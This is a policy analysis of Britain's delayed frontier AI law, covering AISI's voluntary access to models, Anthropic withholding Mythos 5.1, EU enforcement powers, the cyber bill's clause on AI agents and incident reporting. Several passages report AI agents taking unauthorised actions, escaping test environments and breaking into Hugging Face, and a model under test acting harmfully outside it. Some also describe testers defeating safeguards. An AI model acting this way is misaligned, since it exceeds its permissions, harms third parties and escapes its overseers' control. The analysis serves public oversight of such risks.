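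The episode supports the main complaint about relying on goodwill, that it can end without notice, explanation or appeal. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a wider fear in Britain that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models. If the White House had not relented, ministers would have had nothing to enforce.

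But many versions of a British law would also have failed to secure access to Mythos 5.1. A duty limited to models offered in Britain would not have covered it, because Anthropic offered it only in America. Parliament could avoid this by requiring any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to submit all its frontier models. That would demand much more of companies, since Britain would be asking to inspect products that its own citizens could not buy.

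A British Act can't cancel an American order. If the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to share a model with foreigners, the company would have to break either American export law, which carries criminal penalties, or the British Act, which would probably carry a fine. An American company with its staff and computers in America would almost certainly break the British Act and pay the fine.

A British law could help if the White House only asked Anthropic to withhold a model from AISI. Anthropic could reply that it was legally bound to provide it. The White House would then face a choice it did not face in September, between dropping the request and issuing a formal order, which Congress could ask about and the company could challenge in court.

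The rough test for a short law, qh > r, should therefore treat the two kinds of refusal separately. Let q₁ be the yearly chance that a company withholds an important model for its own reasons, and q₂ the chance that it does so because Washington asked. If a law would prevent shares h₁ and h₂ of these refusals, then, ignoring years in which both kinds happen, it improves access if

q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ > r

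Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would stop 60 per cent of companies' own refusals but only 10 per cent of those Washington asks for. If q₁ is 60 per cent and q₂ is 20 per cent, the left side is 38 per cent. If the two are swapped, it is 18 per cent. Companies withhold models equally often in both cases, but the law prevents less than half as many refusals in the second.

The known refusals before 2026, over Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, seem to have been the companies' own decisions, but those of autumn 2026 probably were not. If that is the new pattern, a law has become less useful for securing access just as access has become less reliable. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects the pattern to continue because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another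 two years "unserious".

The episode provides very little evidence about r, the chance that a law would itself cause a refusal. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its rules on online speech. The American official gave a different reason, unrelated to British law. Still, Byrne's remark fairly represents how some Americans would react to another British law aimed at their companies.

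### How often companies have held models back from British customers

The best data on whether regulation delays or prevents a country's access to AI models come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or never, and gives the most likely reason, based on public sources.

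The researchers found that companies had delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7 per cent in Britain (about 26). Together these roughly match the 68 cases whose causes they examined, so a model that came late to both places presumably counts twice.

The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and another nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. Data protection law mattered most, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than those that handle only text.

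Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the website UnHerd, uses the 7 per cent figure to argue that "regulatory friction" already slows British access and that new powers over AI companies could make this worse. The first half is reasonable, because data protection law is regulation and it does seem to have held models up. But every one of the British delays happened without a frontier AI law. The researchers also found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, which Figueiredo (2026) made the headline of *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. (The GDPR is the EU's data protection law.)

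Data protection law is a poor guide to the effects of a testing law. A company that has trained a model on personal data without a lawful basis can't fix that in the week before launch, and may prefer to stay out of the country. A duty to let AISI test a model is much easier to satisfy, because the company has to provide access and some engineers' time, and then it can sell the model.

Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. The researchers think this is because European regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, access depends a good deal on how officials enforce and explain a law, and a British testing law would do least harm to access if companies could tell from the start what it required.

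The delays were also less damaging than one might infer from the 7 per cent figure. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance. The EU waited once, when the public got Claude 3 Opus on Anthropic's website 71 days late, though European developers could build on it at the same time as Americans. Meta accounted for a disproportionate share of the delays and withheld releases, affecting about 15 per cent of its releases in Britain and 26 per cent in the EU. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not hold back any publicly released model from Britain or the EU.

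The data have weaknesses. Companies seldom publish their reasons, and a company that dislikes a regulation has an incentive to blame it for a delay that its own engineers caused. The percentages give a minor update the same weight as a flagship model. Most importantly for Britain, the researchers recorded when customers got a model, not when AISI did. Their figures make Reynolds's fear that British businesses would lose the models look exaggerated, but they don't show whether a company forced to submit to testing would become less generous to the testers.

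The researchers suggested that American national security policy might now be a bigger obstacle for Europe than regulation. The export ban of June 2026, which came just after their data ended, took Fable 5 away from people in Britain who already had access. That is probably the most serious loss of access to frontier AI that British customers have suffered, and no British or European law caused it.

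### The EU has the powers that Britain lacks

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing test of compulsory access. It has placed duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and require access to a model in order to evaluate it. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

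Calder, the imaginary developer, would find such a fine hard to ignore, since the maximum would be £360 million and a six-week wait would cost it £100 million. But the Act doesn't require a company to wait for official testers before it launches a model. It gives the Commission something closer to a right of inspection, so the Commission might find a dangerous model too late.

So far there is little sign that these duties have driven models away. The study's data show no delays to public models between January and May 2026, even though companies had known for years that enforcement would begin that August, and those planning to pull back from Europe might have started by then. But the data end before the Commission could issue fines, and four months of enforcement would be too short to judge by anyway, since a company may behave differently after the first large fine.

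Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from both Europe and Britain, although only Europe had a law, so the case does not support either side on this point.

The original Mythos models are a better case for the voluntary approach. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, whereas AISI had tested the preview in April. A British minister could fairly say that friendly relations had got Britain access first. However, ENISA does not hold the Commission's powers under the AI Act, and most of its wait came before the Commission could use them. AISI had also been working with Anthropic for two years or more and had a specialised testing team ready. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a good institute helps secure access than that a law would hinder it.

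We can't learn how compulsory access would work unless the Commission demands a model from an unwilling company. Reynolds's argument would be much weaker if the company complied and kept selling in Europe, but if it withdrew the model, that would suggest Britain was right to wait.

### What Britain can bargain with

Control over sales is Britain's strongest tool, and the government has already moved to use it. In October 2026 it tabled the clause on AI for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As Smith describes the clause, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could count as a critical supplier and fall under the law if a British energy company or data centre relies on its model.

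This condition is narrower than a general sales ban, because a company that disliked it could stop supplying power stations and still sell to everybody else. It also applies only once an essential service is using the model, so it would not give AISI access before launch. But it is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's warning, because if a power to inspect foreign developers will not drive them out of Britain, a duty to let AISI test their models for a few weeks seems unlikely to do so.

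Public contracts are a weaker tool because the government relies on frontier models to defend its own computers, so it can't credibly threaten to stop using them. On the day Narayan announced that access was safe, he also reported that officials had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and he announced an urgent extension of the programme.

Existing ties to Anthropic did not protect Britain in September either. The company had signed a memorandum with the government in February 2025 and joined a British research partnership on safeguarding AI that July. Both appear in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the official advice to the former Prime Minister about a job with the company. Even if Anthropic employed Sunak, who had announced the first promise of access, it might still keep its best model in the United States if the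 US government preferred that.

The government could use future contracts to require that AISI test any model before a supplier sells it to a department. The agreement with Google DeepMind rules out favouring or punishing a company for signing a memorandum, but this requirement would do neither because it would apply equally to every bidder. It would not need an Act. It would cover only models that the government buys, though most large developers want to sell to the government.

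Google DeepMind's base in London gives Britain more leverage over Google than over the other companies. A court can send orders to a London office, and moving hundreds of researchers would be slow and expensive. This may be why the model Narayan could name in October was a Gemini. But Google also delivered Gemini 2.5 Pro to AISI late, so a London base does not guarantee cooperation. Google's parent is American, and it has agreed to let the US government review its models before release, as Stan notes. Using the London office to put pressure on Google would also give Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to keep their London offices small.

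American officials are most likely to value AISI for its expertise. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. According to AISI, the two institutes had recently jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. American officials have an obvious interest in such findings. AISI also stress-tests the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI, and companies might miss that help if they lost it.

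AISI's expertise would decline without early access, though. Testers keep their skills current by working on the newest models, and some joined the institute for the chance to do so. After a year or two without access, it would have less to offer in exchange for getting it back. Its findings can also irritate the companies. In August 2026 its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the lab. A developer that is about to launch a product may not welcome such findings, although one that wants to fix the problems will be grateful for them.

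Acting with other countries, as Liam Byrne proposes, would make up for the small size of Britain's market, which supplies only 5 per cent of Calder's revenue. If countries supplying 35 per cent of that revenue adopted the same testing rule, leaving them all would cost Calder £4.2 billion a year, and it would presumably find the engineers to support a joint test. The EU already has much of the necessary law, and it shares Britain's grievance, since in September neither its cyber security agency nor AISI had access to Mythos 5.1.

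Andy Burnham's plan for a G20 deal in 2027 is more ambitious, because he wants it to keep AI working for humanity's benefit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention. But the United States and China both belong to the G20, and a deal that both accept may require very little of their companies.

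Neither kind of agreement fully solves the problem of September. The June export ban applied to every foreigner, so it would have cut off a group of countries with 35 per cent of the market along with Britain. Acting as a group gives countries more leverage over a company weighing lost sales than over a government that believes its own security is at stake, although the White House would probably hesitate longer to offend a dozen allies than to offend one.

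### Evidence that would settle the question

AISI holds much of the missing evidence. It knows when it received each model launched since September 2026, and when Anthropic and OpenAI told it to expect a wait. If those dates showed that only the White House's request had interrupted access, a British law would look like a poor remedy. The case for a legal duty would be much stronger if Anthropic had decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 before anybody in Washington asked it to.

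The next American hold on a new model would also help show whether a statute protects access. If Washington let companies share the model with the European Commission because EU law required them to, while AISI waited, that would be good evidence that it does. If both waited equally long, the EU's statute would have made no difference. If AISI got the model first, as it did with Mythos in the spring, ministers could reasonably conclude that Britain was better off without one.

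If researchers continued a count like the one by the Centre for the Governance of AI past August 2026, they would learn whether enforcement has made companies slower to launch in Europe. They would need to record when both official testers and customers received each model, since the British dispute is about both.

Ministers could get part of the answer sooner by asking the companies. The Business Secretary could write to each developer, describe a test lasting a few weeks, and ask whether it would stop selling in Britain or stop working with AISI if the test became compulsory. A company might bluff, but threatening in writing to withdraw over something it already does voluntarily would be awkward.

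## What the delay has cost and what it has gained

Ministers can also do little more than ask when a model is unreleased. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026), Kanishka Narayan promised to "use every power at our disposal" and told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Developers could ignore him, because no British minister has the power to stop a release.

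### What ministers can compel today

Existing powers mostly concern what people do with AI or what it produces, and most belong to regulators. The Information Commissioner can demand documents from a company that handles personal data, including a developer that trains models on it. Ofcom can fine a chatbot's provider if the Online Safety Act covers the service. Ministers can block the sale of a British AI company on national security grounds, set conditions in government contracts, and make regulations under the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

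None of this lets officials require a developer to hand over a model before launch, wait for test results before releasing it, or report that one of its agents has escaped.

In September ministers were exploring stronger powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). Campaigners had already circulated a similar clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), would have given ministers "last-resort" powers in an AI emergency.

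A kill switch would be a poor substitute for early testing. Ministers could order British data centres to stop running a model and British networks to block it, but copies on foreign servers would keep working, as would any open weights already downloaded. Ministers would also need to know that there was an emergency, so the question of who has to tell them would remain.

### The clause on AI agents

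The closest thing Britain has to a frontier AI law is a clause added late to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates 2018 regulations on the computer systems behind essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water, and extends them to data centres and firms that run other companies' IT. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could deal with the risk of losing control of AI. The government tabled the clause a week later, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October.

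The clause lets ministers make regulations on loss of control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The regulations are meant for operators of essential and digital services and can provide for inspections and penalties. The clause changes nothing until ministers write the regulations. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that they will come later, along with an industry consultation.

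People disagree about the clause's scope. Smith reads it as a power over AI companies anywhere in the world, while the government's factsheet presents it as a measure for the operators of essential and digital services.

Smith is right that being based abroad, in California for example, does not exempt a company. The bill covers companies that provide relevant services in Britain wherever they are established, as the law firm Travers Smith explains in *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. But the clause covers only companies that the rest of the bill regulates, and a developer could come under it in two ways.

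One route is for the developer to provide a regulated digital service itself. It is not obvious whether a model counts as one, and UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes amendments that peers tabled in August to find out. The other route is designation as a critical supplier. In the bill as introduced, a regulator can designate a company only if it supplies a regulated operator directly and a failure in its systems could seriously disrupt the service. That could cover OpenAI if a water company bought agents from it. The power is hard to apply to Smith's example of an open-weight model, because a developer in Hangzhou that put its weights on the internet two years ago is not directly supplying anyone.

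The clause could reach a foreign developer only through a British service that depends on that developer. The factsheet reflects the clause's purpose more closely, but a determined minister might use the clause more as Smith describes.

Suppose a British electricity network uses agents built on a model from Calder, an imaginary Californian developer with annual revenue of £12 billion, and a regulator designates Calder as a critical supplier. Regulations could then require Calder to report when an agent exceeds its instructions, and let inspectors examine how Calder supervises the agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the planned maximum penalty under the general regime is £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the AI regulations used the same ceiling, Calder could be fined up to £480 million.

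But when Calder finishes training Calder 6, no British service is using it yet, so AISI would have no more right to see it than before. The clause gives nobody power over pre-release access, and a developer could comply with every regulation made under it without sending AISI a model.

The bill was also not yet law by early December. The Lords gave it a third reading on 2 November, and the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

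The way the clause was introduced is a small drawback of the delay. Smith complained that the government had tabled it at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left one day to examine it properly. A frontier AI bill would have had a second reading on the principle, a committee to take evidence and months for companies and campaigners to find mistakes. The clause instead creates a broad power and leaves the important decisions to regulations, which MPs and peers can normally only accept or reject whole.

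### Nobody has to report an escape

Under the cyber bill, a regulated company would have 24 hours after learning of a serious incident to send a first notification, and 72 hours to send a fuller report. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on hacking, would see both. Data centres and digital firms would then have to tell the customers probably harmed by the incident. Business Quarter explains that the duty would also cover incidents that compromise a system without interrupting the service.

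These duties fall on the company that suffers the breach. If an agent escaped from a laboratory and broke into a British data centre, the data centre's operator would have to report the breach but the agent's developer would not, even though the developer might have noticed first and would know much more about what the agent was doing.

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Britain has no such requirement, so its officials rely on companies telling them voluntarily, the Americans passing the news on, or journalists finding out.

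MPs raised the gap in February 2026, during the bill's committee stage. In an exchange published as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, one MP proposed amendments on AI in incident reporting, and the minister asked the MP to withdraw them. He said that singling out AI would put "an undue priority" on one kind of risk, that the bill was "technology-agnostic", and that the government was dealing with AI risks in other ways, especially through AISI. The MP withdrew the amendment. Eight months later the government tabled its own clause on AI.

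Accepting the February amendments would have given both Houses most of a year to work on the wording, though it would not have brought a duty into force by the summer, because the bill was still in Parliament. The exchange is also another case of a minister answering a request for legal duties by pointing to AISI, which can't require anyone to report anything.

A reporting duty would help prevent repeat incidents, because a prompt account of how agents got out of one company's test environment lets other companies check their own. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in the first place. In October Narayan said the government would look at how to identify and report near misses, and that officials were drawing up plans for responding when agents cause serious harm. Planning a response needs no Act of Parliament, so the government could have begun doing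 so years earlier, even without the bill.

### Anthropic's refusal to show MPs the METR report

Letters from the first week of December 2026 show the lack of a right to information most clearly. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had studied how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR internal data and documents for the study, and the version of the report that MPs could read had passages blacked out. On 27 November Liam Byrne, as chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the full text.

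On 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) to release the missing passages. She wrote that they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She accepted that leaving them out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

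Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the passages from the public but said Anthropic could still show them to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The findings that Anthropic did confirm explain why he wanted the rest. According to White, METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" seen between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI in research caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agreed. If both are right, AI is now measurably speeding up the development of its successors, and MPs can't check the analysis behind that conclusion.

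Byrne has the stronger argument about confidentiality. Select committees take evidence in private, and Anthropic had already shared the material with an outside organisation. White could reply that eleven MPs and their staff are more likely to leak than a specialist evaluator with a reputation to protect, and that a leak would speed up the race that worries the committee. That risk is a better reason to have members read the report in a locked room, an ordinary precaution, than to refuse them access altogether.

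A Commons committee can formally order people in Britain to produce documents, but it has little means of enforcing the order. The House of Commons can find a person in contempt and reprimand them, but it has not fined anyone since 1666. Anthropic's documents are, in any case, mostly in California.

Passing the frontier AI bill that Labour described would probably not have helped in this episode. Peter Kyle's early 2024 version covered test data, and his later one covered access to models. METR's report measures how fast a company works, not how one model behaves, so neither version would have covered it. Ministers would have needed a general power to demand information about AI research, and even that would normally let a regulator see the documents, not a committee of MPs. Britain would gain from such a power, but nobody in government had proposed one when the delays began.

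White's letter also shows how far the industry's position has moved. While declining the request, she noted that Dario Amodei had that week published five principles for safety legislation. One was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. To enforce such a limit, officials would have to measure the speed, which would require roughly the information that Anthropic was declining to give Parliament.

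### Does the lack of a law slow the use of AI?

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggest that the delay also has an economic cost. They cite OECD estimates that AI could raise annual growth in British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, which the committee values at up to £38 billion in extra output each year. They argue that businesses and the public will not take up AI if they do not trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged trust.

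If distrust held back a tenth of the largest estimate, it would cost £3.8 billion a year, far more than AISI's budget. But it is a guess that a testing law would increase trust. A firm may avoid AI because a chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund, and six weeks of tests for pathogens and hacking would not reassure it. A serious accident probably would reduce the use of AI, so a law that prevented one might save several times what it cost. The economic cost of the delay therefore depends on whether the law would work.

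### What AISI found and what companies fixed

The gains include the growth of AISI, which has more than four times as many technical staff as in early 2024. Its planned core budget is £240 million over the four years from 2026/27, a large sum for a body with no powers.

The money has paid for useful measurements. In its trends report of December 2025, AISI wrote that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly one time in ten in early 2024. Four months later, the Mythos preview succeeded in the simulated network attack. Those two results alone would show a minister that the danger from AI hacking had changed in kind within about two years.

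AISI's findings on safeguards are more encouraging. Its testers took about 10 minutes to find a method that reliably defeated one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with another model released six months later. A determined expert can still get past the safeguards, but someone with less skill or patience may well give up.

Companies have changed their products after AISI's tests. In September 2025 OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said it restructured part of its safeguards after its work with AISI and the American institute uncovered an attack, because a patch would have left similar attacks open. These are the companies' own accounts, and the companies had no reason to list the advice they rejected. Even so, the best result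 of testing is a fix before a criminal finds the weakness, and AISI got several such fixes without a legal power.

Testing has risks too. In July 2026, a model that AISI was testing took harmful actions outside the test. A law on developers would not have prevented this, since AISI was running the test, but the incident is a good argument for applying any future reporting duty to government testers as well as companies.

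The staff, the money and most of the findings came from having a testing institute, and Britain could have had them with a law as well. Sunak founded AISI and Labour kept funding it, and neither decision required postponing the bill. Labour planned to pass the bill and keep AISI.

Only benefits that a law would have undermined count as gains from the delay. If compulsory testing had made OpenAI's engineers more guarded, AISI might have submitted fewer reports of weaknesses or waited longer for replies. Its researchers might also have lost time to notices, deadlines and lawyers. If a law had taken up a fifth of the time of 100 specialists, Britain would have lost the work of 20 people. That is a real loss, but it would still have left the institute at more than three times its size in early 2024.

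### Whether waiting produced better rules

Ministers can also say that by waiting they have avoided writing the wrong law, though the value of that depends on how bad an early law would have been.

Let V₁ be the good that an early law would do each year, and V₂ the good that a better-informed one would do if Parliament waited T years to pass it. Waiting gives up T × V₁ at first and then gains V₂ − V₁ every year, so the number of years it takes to pay off after the later law arrives is

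T × V₁ / (V₂ − V₁)

With invented numbers, if the early law is worth 10 a year, the later one is worth 12 and the wait is two years, the country loses 20 during the wait and then recovers 2 a year, so it breaks even ten years after the later law takes effect. If the early law would have aimed at the wrong danger and been worth only 4 a year, the country loses 8 and then recovers 8 a year, so it breaks even after one year.

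The cyber bill gives some idea of which case is more realistic. When ministers introduced it in November 2025, they meant it to apply to any technology. By September 2026 they had widened the data that companies must consider when deciding whether to report an incident, as Howse describes, and in October they added AI agents. The bill had gone out of date in under a year, which supports the argument for waiting. But ministers amended it rather than starting again, and left the details that change fastest to regulations.

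A frontier AI Act passed in 2025 would probably have become outdated in the same way, because it would have missed much of what companies do with models internally. But testing before release is still worth having in 2026, or Narayan would not have spent the autumn trying to keep it. An incomplete law is much closer to the first example than the second. Parliament can also amend an Act, so the country would not have been stuck with the early version for ten years.

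A better argument for patience is that Britain can now learn from others. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and California's law has been in operation since January. A British drafter in 2027 could copy what worked and avoid their mistakes. Ministers had neither example to learn from in 2024, because neither law was operating yet. They did not give this as their reason for waiting, but Britain may still benefit.

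### When a frontier AI law could have been in force

A fair estimate of the delay's downsides depends on when the law would have started to apply. The cyber bill is the obvious comparison, because the government announced it in the same King's Speech as the promise on frontier AI, in July 2024, and the same department was responsible for both.

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records most of what happened next:

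- 12 November 2025: ministers introduce the bill, nearly 16 months after the King's Speech.
- 6 January 2026: second reading in the Commons.
- February 2026: the Commons committee goes through it, finishing on the 24th.
- 16 June 2026: report stage and third reading in the Commons.
- 14 July 2026: second reading in the Lords.
- 1 and 3 September 2026: committee stage in the Lords.

The Lords then gave it a third reading on 2 November, more than 27 months after the King's Speech.

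If ministers had handled a frontier AI bill at the same pace, it would not have helped in the autumn of 2026. Peers would have been starting on its first clauses on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without sending it to AISI.

A frontier AI bill might have moved even more slowly than the cyber bill. The cyber bill was in development for more than five years, according to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, and it built on regulations that had existed since 2018. It also had no organised opposition, although peers defeated the government twice in October, over regular reviews of the law and a register of hostile foreign powers. A frontier AI bill would have had only a few speeches by Kyle to build on, and it would have annoyed Washington.

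Scrutiny, however, took up little of the time. Sixteen weeks passed between the end of the Commons committee and the next stage, including the end of the parliamentary session. *Cyber security* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that the King's Speech of May 2026 confirmed the bill would carry over into the next session. Without that wait, the bill could have gone from introduction to its last stages in a little over nine months.

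The third bill from that department shows how quickly legislation could pass. Ministers introduced the data bill in October 2024, and it became law eight months later, in June 2025, despite a long fight over copyright. It had a head start because much of it came from a Conservative bill that lapsed at the election.

The duties in an Act also take effect some time after it passes. A short Act that sets out the duty itself could take effect after two months, the usual minimum. The Online Safety Act needed codes of practice, and its first main duties began about 17 months after it became law.

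The table applies both intervals to a frontier AI bill promised in July 2024. The middle row assumes that Kyle met his private target of Christmas 2024 and that the bill then spent 13 months in Parliament, roughly the minimum the cyber bill will take.

| Timetable | Introduced | Passed | In force after 2 months | In force after 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As slow as the cyber bill | November 2025 | December 2026 at the earliest | February 2027 | May 2028 |
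| Kyle's Christmas target, then 13 months | December 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | June 2027 |
| As fast as the data bill | October 2024 | June 2025 | August 2025 | November 2026 |

Only two of the six dates fall before September 2026, and both would have required a simple duty that did not depend on codes of practice. If the government had moved as fast as it did on data protection but then regulated as it did on online safety, it would still have had no working law when Anthropic withheld its model.

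California legislators introduced a frontier AI bill in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect the following January. The law requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but not to let the state test models before release. Pre-release testing takes more work to set up.

At the cyber bill's pace, a short bill introduced in June 2025 would have passed in July 2026 and could have applied from September. Kyle instead swapped the short bill for a long one that June, after which ministers could no longer have had a law in force by September 2026 at that pace. Later decisions by Liz Kendall or Andy Burnham's government could not have changed this, and their delays affect 2027 and beyond.

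Having a bill in Parliament would also have helped because bills are hard to drop by accident. When Burnham abolished DSIT, the head of a cyber security think tank warned that the cyber bill might stall, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But responsibility for cyber security moved to the culture department, and peers began line-by-line scrutiny of the bill six weeks later. The unpublished work on compulsory AI testing had lapsed around the time Starmer left. If a frontier AI bill had reached the Commons by then, it would have had a draft and a slot in the timetable, and a new prime minister would have had to decide to drop it.

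### What the law would have changed

This example uses the middle row of the table and a law like the minimal one described earlier, with a notice period and 21 days of testing, in force from March 2026.

The bill would have made the clearest difference to that summer's incomplete tests of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5. It would have given AISI three weeks with each model and required the companies to supply the version they meant to release. Nobody can know whether the extra days would have revealed anything dangerous, but rushed tests tend to miss things, so the loss was probably more than procedural.

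AISI would also have had a right to be told about new models that Meta and xAI offered in Britain. The lack of this right may be the delay's largest drawback, and it is the hardest to measure because outsiders don't know what those companies have shared. If they have been sending AISI their models all along, the law would have added very little.

The rest of the year's trouble is a poor fit for the charge that delay caused it:

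- The break-in at Hugging Face came before any duty tied to release would have begun.
- The American export ban in June took models away from British users by order of a foreign government.
- Mythos 5.1 was not on offer in Britain, so this law would have missed it.
- METR's unredacted report would have stayed with Anthropic.
- Late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025, came too early for even the fastest timetable.

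By this estimate, without the bill Britain had missed about six months of better testing by September 2026, and some knowledge about companies that disclose little. That loss is smaller than campaigners imply but larger than the gain from the delay, unless a law would have seriously damaged AISI's relations with the companies, which nobody has yet shown.

The harm from the delay will grow, because the bill's introduction keeps slipping while models improve. If ministers introduced a short bill in January 2027 and it took 13 months to pass and two to come into force, AISI would have its first legal right to a model in April 2028. If the whole industry is improving its models at twice the earlier rate, as METR found for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, those 15 months would bring as much progress as 30 months at the rate when Kyle first promised the law.
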